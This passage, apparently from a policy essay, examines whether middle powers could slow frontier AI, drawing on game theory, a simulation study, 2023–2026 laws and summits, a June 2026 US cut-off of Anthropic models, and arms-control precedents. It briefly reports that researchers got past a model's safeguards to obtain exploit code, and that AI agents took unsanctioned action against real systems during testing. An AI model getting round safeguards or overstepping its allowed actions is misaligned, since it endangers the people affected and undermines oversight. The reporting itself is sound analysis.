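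The biggest problem is that governments see the harm from too much caution about AI every year, as citizens wait longer for products and companies complain, but may see no harm from too little caution until a catastrophe that nobody can learn from. Competition between states could therefore push middle powers to seek access to AI even if Conjecture and ControlAI are right about the danger. Waltz's argument is best read as a prediction about what governments will do under pressure, and it gives little reason to think that the policies that survive are wise.

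### Many outcomes can be stable

Repeated games have another property that limits how much incentives can explain. According to the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable if the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. (Game theorists had known the result informally before anyone published it, which is how it got its name.)

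If the victim of a defection gets 0 in the first example, where T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1, two patient states could cooperate in every round and receive 3 each. They could also take turns exploiting each other and average about 5, or defect forever and receive 1. All three patterns are stable because a state that deviated alone would do worse. Knowing the payoffs isn't enough to tell which one they will choose.

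Two superpowers might settle into agreed limits with inspections, or into a permanent race with a hotline for emergencies. A chip supplier and its patron could trade the same machines for many different amounts of access. So when two governments in similar positions end up with different arrangements, both may still be acting in their own interests.

Shared beliefs are an obvious candidate for what selects among these outcomes, as Goldstein and Keohane suggested. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate look for a solution that each expects the other to expect. Beliefs about who has the right to make rules can supply that solution, as with Trump's preference for writing guardrails together with Xi. A rule made by thirty countries might be as stable as one made by two, but only if enough governments expected the others to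 follow it.

When an idea helps select a stable outcome, that outcome makes the idea harder to dislodge. If everyone expects a race, a government that races sees its rivals racing too and concludes that it was right. Repeating the game would strengthen this belief, because governments that act on it keep producing the behaviour that confirms it.

### Forty-three simulated races

If the situation makes states race whatever their leaders believe, putting different people in charge shouldn't change much. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

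Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn covered two years. Teams took policy actions, some of them secret, and divided their research effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. If a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually decided the outcome, and the amount of safety work done influenced the roll.

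No team delayed that final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every session. Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to defect. In quite a few sessions, the losing side attacked the leader's project.

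The players' backgrounds make this striking. At least 39 of the sessions included people with expert knowledge of AI, and in at least 25, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI more than most people do. Almost every session had at least one team that championed safety. If players like these still deployed the technology, their position in the game evidently influenced them more than their private fears did.

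Players' preferences did matter at other points. Those with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. An American election that moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted earlier agreements, though how much depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Some teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and those sessions often ended better. So the situation seems to have driven players' decisions mainly in the last turns, and they had more freedom to choose before then.

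That pattern fits the theory of repeated games, since the threat of later retaliation disappears in the last turns. But the game's design may also have produced it. The rules gave each team conditions for winning, and players knew the session would soon end, whereas real leaders rarely know that they are in the last round.

There are other reasons for caution. The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had no comparison group that played under different incentives, so they couldn't directly test whether the situation caused the racing. Players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, who found Chinese roles harder to play. The players also acted as they thought leaders would, so the results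 may reflect what people expect from governments as much as how governments behave.

The evidence on middle powers is even weaker, because no middle power had a regular team. In early, unstructured versions of the game, the designers added actors that neither did advanced AI research nor governed those who did. These actors had few options and seldom changed the outcome. In the main sessions, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they made conflict more likely. A game in which the Dutch or South Korean government had its own team and could withhold supplies would be a much better test.

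Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that changing how AI is developed requires changing the incentives of powerful actors, and that informing or lobbying them isn't enough. The sessions support this conclusion for the end of a race. But because teams had more freedom earlier in the race, what governments believe several years before AGI may determine which incentives they face when AGI is close.

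### What repetition can wear down

Repetition works best on beliefs about how to achieve a goal. A government may believe that a national AI model will pay for itself, or that Washington is bluffing about tariffs. It will learn whether it is right from the annual budget or the next trade dispute. If it is wrong, its ministers can change the policy without giving up anything they value for its own sake. Most technological nationalism probably contains beliefs of this kind, and so do many objections to foreign AI products.

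A repeated game can also make a government stop acting on a conviction it still holds, as Mitterrand's did. Other states may mistake this for a change of mind, but the government can return to its old policy if the penalty for it falls.

Repetition has much less effect on what a government ultimately wants, such as independence or equality with a stronger neighbour. Penalties can even strengthen such aims by confirming that the neighbour is hostile. Repetition also can't settle whether superintelligence is coming or would be dangerous, because trade negotiations provide no evidence about either.

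## What governments have done since 2023

Middle powers have had three years of summits, lawmaking and American pressure in which to show what they want from AI. Their laws are a good place to start because passing a law takes more effort than giving a speech.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed comparison of these laws is the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen individual jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The team chose them for regional spread, and partly for the languages its members could read.

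Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using the same search terms everywhere and ignoring news reports. They recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, so readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody checked.

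Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have them in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area, and few of the provisions are legally binding. Definitions of general-purpose AI mostly appear in strategies and guidance, where precision matters least, and three quarters of the binding instruments never define the term.

The prohibitions matter most for the pace of AI development. They target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on making fake intimate images, for example, leaves a developer free to train a more powerful model, whereas a ban on a dangerous capability would force the developer to test for it before release and might keep some models off the market.

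Schwab and colleagues used AI to help extract much of the text. They left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. They also left out computing programmes, training schemes and industrial strategy, which they acknowledge many governments consider the more pressing half of AI policy. A country can therefore look cautious in their data while spending heavily to speed up AI development.

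### Summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have also met at four large AI summits since 2023, and Switzerland will host the next one.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power refused |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety and shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | China |
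| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power refused |
| Geneva, 2027 | Not yet written | – | – |

At Bletchley Park, the United States, China and most of the important middle powers agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within them. No other summit has come as close to slowing AI, but the companies chose the limits themselves and no government can enforce the promise.

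The emphasis then moved from danger to opportunity. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron advertised €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government declined to sign the fairly mild final statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The New Delhi summit was mostly about bringing AI to poorer countries. The American delegation there rejected global governance of AI, but the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary.

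Canada, France, India and Japan signed all four texts, although the first was a warning about catastrophe and the last was mostly praise for AI. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they believe. The hosts' preferences are clearer. Britain under Rishi Sunak wanted to discuss safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted development.

Most UN resolutions on AI also reveal little about where individual governments stand, because the General Assembly passed them without a vote. They include an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024, a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI in July 2024, and one in August 2025 that created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance.

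Governments had to take sides in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel's forty members. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. An earlier resolution on autonomous weapons passed 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia among the opponents. Middle powers are clearly willing to outvote a great power, at least when they give up little by doing so. The panel can write reports but can't restrict anyone, and the weapons resolution concerns how armies use AI rather than how fast developers build it.

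### Eight governments

National policies are more informative because they involve money and political risk. The rough judgments below come from comparing similar states and from following individual states as their incentives change.

| Government | Main act | Effect on the pace of frontier AI | Incentive explanation | Ideological explanation | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Set up an institute to test frontier models, then postponed binding rules | Very little | American trade and investment | Early concern about catastrophe | Incentives |
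| France | Promoted French AI and data centres | Speeds it up slightly | Plentiful nuclear power and a national champion | National independence | Ideology, helped by incentives |
| Canada | Endorsed calls for control while investing in a domestic developer | Very little | Fear of dependence on the US | Belief in multilateral rules | Incentives |
| Japan | Passed a law promoting AI, without penalties | Speeds it up | Ageing workforce and chip industry | Technological nationalism | Incentives |
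| South Korea | Passed a mild safety law and funded national models | Speeds it up | Memory-chip exports | National prestige | Incentives |
| India | Relied on voluntary guidelines | Speeds it up slightly | IT services and foreign investment | Development first | Both |
| UAE | Began a huge data-centre campus with American companies | Speeds it up | Income after oil | Rulers' wish to be seen as modern | Incentives |
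| Brazil | Passed a strict AI bill in the Senate | None so far | Few frontier AI jobs to lose | Human rights and digital sovereignty | Ideology |

*Own assessments.*

The UK is the clearest example of incentives driving policy. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Then Trump took office, and Britain wanted a trade deal and American investment. Under the same prime minister, the government postponed the bill, refused to sign the Paris statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers are unlikely to have thought the danger had passed, since the institute kept finding evidence of it. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during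 testing.

France offers some evidence that ideology matters. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, when its leading developer, Mistral, was seven months old. By 2026 Macron was calling for better regulation of frontier models. A change of leader can't explain the difference, because he was president throughout. He consistently wanted France to have its own AI industry and some independence from America. That policy also suits Mistral and a country with electricity to sell, so the case for ideology is far from conclusive. But incentives may not fully explain it, since Britain has a comparable economy and at least as strong an AI sector, and has accepted dependence on America much more readily.

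In Canada, a draft AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Mark Carney's government initially put growth ahead of regulation. In 2026 it endorsed two international statements on the dangers of frontier AI and announced $1.6 billion for Cohere, the Canadian developer. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau complained in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the prime minister "doesn't seem to like actual regulators". Carney's policies make sense for a leader who wants to depend less on Washington and thinks international rules and a domestic developer might help. He may also be sincerely worried about AI. The danger became more visible in 2026 as Canada's incentives changed, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced him.

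Japan and South Korea have similar incentives, because both have ageing populations, supply the chip industry and depend on American protection. Their AI policies are also similar, as we would expect if incentives matter most. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The liberal Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, wanted the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, as did his conservative predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol.

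India and Brazil are harder to explain by incentives alone. Both are large democracies that import most of their frontier AI and distrust rules written in rich countries. India chose voluntary guidelines, while in December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill with substantial fines. Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating in the summer of 2026. Part of the reason for the difference is that India has a huge IT services industry with American customers.

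Brazil's government also came under more pressure in 2025, when Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods and opened a trade investigation that covered digital policy. President Lula kept demanding regulation, including at the UN in September 2026. This is fairly good evidence of conviction, though defying Trump was also popular with Brazilian voters. The bill would mostly govern how people use AI, and while Congress was considering it, Lula's government offered tax breaks to data centres.

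The UAE is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 it also joined a call for measures to control frontier AI. It is hard to think of a conviction that would lead a government to do both, but a small, rich state that wants good relations with everyone has an obvious reason to. Trump's ban on American data centres abroad may show how much the UAE's interest in the campus has kept it from calling for further controls.

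### The American cut-off of June 2026

Another test had already taken place in June 2026, when the United States changed the incentives of its allies overnight.

In April, Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. These partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. A press report in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries, including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported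 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

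The US government's order to Anthropic was its broadest restriction yet on foreign access to an American frontier model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow failure, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but it published a list of the other models it had tested.

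The US order did not exempt allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that it treated Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like any other foreign country, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but that ENISA lost its access.

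The United States reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too, but organisations not on the approved list still needed a licence. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request.

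The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It made no comparable promise to allied governments and was still discussing with Washington which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

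### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. European officials had long worried that Washington might use American technology as a "kill switch", and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the allies as unsettled when they arrived. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies.

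The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that it was in both America's and Europe's interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models", The National (2026) reported. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

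AI executives attended a working session with G7 leaders for the first time (G7 Research Group, 2026). At the session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada agreed, but nothing binding followed, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

G7 leaders adopted nine joint statements, including one on cancer and one on migrant smuggling, but none devoted to frontier AI. They addressed the subject in one paragraph of the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), asking finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and cybersecurity experts to share information. At his closing press conference, Macron said that better regulation should keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes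 and people who threatened security (Macron, *G7*, 2026). He said the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" and that ministers would continue the work in September.

For nearly three weeks, the incentives of many governments had changed sharply, while their leaders and principles had stayed the same. If these governments had believed strongly in precaution, one might expect an official to have said that a model with doubtful safeguards should stay off the market until independent testers had checked it. The leaders at Evian instead wanted access back, and several wanted more AI at home. Leicht would have predicted this, and it is a poor sign for a coalition against superintelligence.

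The order came closer to slowing frontier AI than anything a middle power has done. It took Anthropic's most capable models off the market for eighteen days and applied to many of the people who build them. But a government could favour a pause for everyone and still resent one aimed at foreigners, especially when the evidence for it looked weak. So the reaction at Evian is better evidence that allies dislike being excluded than that they would oppose a fair slowdown.

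Ideology may also have influenced how governments interpreted the shock. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article, notes that the Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty only a week before the order. It also reports similar warnings from across the French political spectrum. The leader of the far-right National Rally warned that countries without their own models would depend on other powers, and the centrist former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that Europe had to avoid becoming a vassal. French parties have shared a belief in national independence since de Gaulle, and the order gave them a new argument for it, so their agreement doesn't prove that incentives override party ideology.

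European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own capable models, while Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the joint European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable and should instead secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. All three wanted reliable access to good models and disagreed mainly about what would work. Governments that share values and suffer the same shock could divide in the same way.

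Governments stayed interested in home-grown AI after access to Fable 5 was restored, which suggests that immediate incentives weren't all that mattered. In October, Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputer network, which includes 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. In the same week, the Canadian government announced its stake in Cohere, which was effectively taking over Germany's leading AI developer, Aleph Alpha. Technological nationalism could explain these moves, but so could prudence. The order had shown governments that they could suddenly lose access on a Friday evening, and they still had reason to guard against that after it was reversed.

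### Calls for control in the autumn

Governments became more interested in restraint after the summer. On 21 September, at the UN General Assembly, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier AI models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that Norway and Finland led the group, which also included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE. This appears to be the same statement that the UK–Canada partnership text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* calls the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

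This is the most significant joint step middle powers have taken. Its signatories include rich and less rich countries, democracies and autocracies, and neither superpower. But Chatham House describes it as "just a call to action", and controlling a model doesn't necessarily delay it. A government could satisfy the call for control by requiring tests before release, restricting who may use a model, or capping training.

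The timing is weak evidence about motives. Demands for access and sovereignty followed the American order within days. The call for control came later, after OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had published accounts of AI agents attacking or interfering with real systems. New evidence of danger may therefore have done more to prompt that call than the loss of access did. But governments take months to negotiate such texts, and the June order probably contributed to this one.

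The UK didn't sign the statement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead used his speech to the General Assembly to commit Britain to leading work on a global agreement, and he plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. As in Paris in 2025, Britain may have been reluctant to join a statement that Washington would dislike. It might also have wanted to lead its own initiative. In either case, British ministers could still agree with the signatories about AI.

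A smaller group of countries issued the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and Global News also names Japan. Ten AI companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to permit some independent testing, warn governments early about serious incidents, and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed.

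The promise to shut systems down could in principle delay a developer, but only after something had gone wrong, and the company could keep training its next model in the meantime. The agreement is voluntary, but it is somewhat stronger than a statement by governments alone, because companies that build frontier models made the promises themselves and would look bad if they broke them.

Most other responses to the incidents of 2026 would help governments notice harm or recover from it. Britain is considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents. Britain and Canada have agreed to develop compatible security standards and to explore coordinated evaluations. Canada has also suggested an international "technology stability board", modelled on the body set up after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulation. The board could restrict frontier models if governments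 gave it enough power, but nobody has settled who would belong to it or what it could order a company to do.

Australia opened an inquiry into the breach of the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The inquiry doesn't itself slow AI development, but it could change domestic politics in a way that summits haven't. Voters care about their medical records, so if investigators blame a foreign developer's AI system, ministers would have a reason to act that is unrelated to superintelligence or human survival. They might still prefer to tighten security on government websites, which would avoid a dispute with Washington.

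### Governments, parliamentarians and former leaders

As of early December 2026, no middle-power government had publicly adopted a policy of slowing frontier AI worldwide. The EU has the strongest binding rules, but they apply to models that companies put on its market, and European leaders want better models of their own. The signatories of the September call have made the strongest statements, but none has announced an export ban, a cap on training or a deadline by which developers must accept limits. A few are paying to expand AI at home.

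Support for banning the most dangerous AI development comes mostly from people who don't run governments. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. An October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it.

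Parliamentarians can pressure ministers, and some will become ministers themselves. But campaigners sometimes overstate what these names show by presenting them as evidence of what countries want. Backbenchers don't have to negotiate with Washington, and former presidents no longer have to protect their country's exports. Britain's Labour Party also supported binding rules in opposition, then postponed them within a year of taking office.

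## Earlier attempts by smaller states to restrain great powers

No middle power has yet tried to stop a superpower from building AI, but smaller states have tried several times to limit the weapons of stronger ones. Four of these attempts suggest what such a campaign can achieve. An agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how trade restrictions can help.

### The landmine ban

In May 1996, more than 40 states supported a ban on landmines, but UN talks ended without one because decisions required consensus. According to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Canada then offered to host a meeting of those states. There, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly invited them to sign a complete ban by December 1997. Bob Lawson lists Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway and South Africa among the first supporters. His list includes none of the five permanent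 members of the UN Security Council.

Canada had abandoned the consensus rule, so no great power could block the landmine treaty. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo, asked for an exception for Korea among other changes, and withdrew when it didn't get them. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, found that the dispute led to no substantive changes in the draft. That December, 122 countries signed, including Britain and France but not the United States, Russia or China. Canada gave up little by leading the campaign, since it had few uses for mines and Washington didn't retaliate.

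For about fifteen years, the ban worked better than its membership would suggest. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, listed only 12 that still made them or kept the option to do so, and members had destroyed more than 55 million. Legal trade almost disappeared. By the late 2000s, the campaign could confirm new use by only two governments, Myanmar and Russia. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013.

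Even the United States largely stopped using antipersonnel mines, but it probably already valued them less, since it had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the landmine ban treaty. It sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration has since reversed earlier limits on their use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

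Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave Russia's neighbours a reason to want mines again. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026, the first members to do so, citing the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines. That is more than a quarter of the number all members have destroyed in total.

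Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a country's withdrawal doesn't take effect while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and it now makes mines that drones can drop.

Casualties rose to 6,929 in 2025. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the ban, account for half of them, so the total is weak evidence of how well members comply. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) still counts 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. But the five departures fit the incentive explanation well, because these governments accepted the ban while they thought they wouldn't need mines and left when the threat grew.

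### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Campaigners tried the same method on nuclear weapons. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and others arranged negotiations through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and 122 countries voted for the resulting treaty in July 2017. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

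None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any member of NATO. Most parties had never had nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by joining. States that relied on American military help had more to lose. Sweden voted for the text but didn't sign it, reportedly after the American defence secretary warned that signing would damage military cooperation.

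There is no sign that the treaty has changed what the nuclear powers do. The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* describes American and Russian modernisation, a growing Chinese arsenal and a planned French increase. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, and some pension funds have sold their shares in companies that help make them. If this strategy works at all, it will probably take decades.

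South Africa, which is presiding over the conference, argues that international tension makes disarmament more urgent (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)). Poland and Finland drew the opposite conclusion about mines. Conviction may partly explain the difference, but South Africa also has no neighbour like Russia.

### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

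In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that nuclear states stop supplying the weapons to other countries and that those countries agree not to build them. The United States wanted to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and the State Department called Aiken's proposal "potentially dangerous", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one mild paragraph about the danger of more nuclear states. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, including America's allies.

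The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes how Aiken returned with a new version of the Irish resolution every year. Irish opposition politicians complained that a tiny country was making enemies of its friends, and the deputy prime minister also criticised the plan, but Ireland suffered no serious penalty. Aiken made little progress with Washington until John F. Kennedy replaced Dwight Eisenhower in 1961. That December the General Assembly unanimously approved the resolution, with wording that avoided the question of NATO's nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union then took charge of the negotiations, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign in 1968.

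Ireland had supplied the outline of the bargain, but the superpowers had their own reasons to want it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. Reviewing this argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the rough equality of the two arsenals. Irish persuasion plays a small part in both accounts.

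The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented a great deal of proliferation. *Durable institution under fire* notes that more than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them. But the treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't have the bomb. The superpowers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and then kept building, until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

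A similar treaty on AI might suit the United States and China. They could agree to stop other countries from training frontier models while continuing to train their own. This wouldn't slow the two leaders, and middle powers would have given up their chance to build a frontier model.

### New Zealand's nuclear ban

New Zealand tried to control only its own harbours. David Lange's Labour government, elected in July 1984, refused to admit ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy never confirmed or denied which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. When the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which probably carried none, New Zealand refused on 4 February 1985. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, Lange thought that admitting the ship while any doubt remained would look like surrender.

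Within days Washington cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, and in 1986 it formally suspended its security guarantee. Cronic explains in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that New Zealand mattered little to American strategy, but US officials feared that more useful allies, above all Australia, would copy it. Te Ara's *Cold War abates* adds that they also worried about Japan.

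New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships and made it law in 1987. Lange considered admitting ships that ran on nuclear power but carried no nuclear weapons, and dropped the idea after a public outcry. The conservative National Party had opposed the ban, but promised in 1990 to keep it. This is good evidence of conviction, because the country kept the ban under both parties, even after losing something valuable.

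New Zealand lost less than it might have when the United States ended its security guarantee over the nuclear ban. Many New Zealanders had wanted to keep both the ban and the alliance, but the end of the guarantee caused "little public stir" because the country felt safe, the International Churchill Society (2015) notes. South Korea or Estonia would feel much less safe without American protection. President Reagan also chose not to punish New Zealand economically, whereas Trump has already threatened tariffs over foreign technology rules.

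New Zealand's ban had little effect on the American navy, which continued to visit Australia and Japan. Denmark came closest to following New Zealand. In 1988 its parliament voted to have the government remind visiting warships of Denmark's own ban on nuclear weapons. The prime minister called an election over the vote, and his next government softened the rule. The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s because the Cold War was ending, not because of New Zealand's ban. No American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016.

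An AI law that applies only at home could end the same way. A country can keep a model out of its hospitals and ministries, and may accept the drawbacks of doing so, while the laboratory continues to train the next one.

### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals, mostly used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, that were destroying the ozone layer. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that hadn't joined. From 1990, members couldn't import the chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they couldn't export to them. They later stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

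Each new member made staying out more expensive, since outsiders lost another customer and supplier. South Korea, which exported many refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Money also helped bring in China and India, which joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. Every country in the UN has now ratified the protocol, and members have phased out nearly all of the substances it originally covered.

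The Montreal Protocol's trade measures are the best precedent for the sanctions that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, but an important difference is that the United States wanted the protocol. It had banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978, and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, was developing substitutes. The trade measures therefore used the American market to support the agreement, and nobody has shown that they would have worked if the United States had opposed it.

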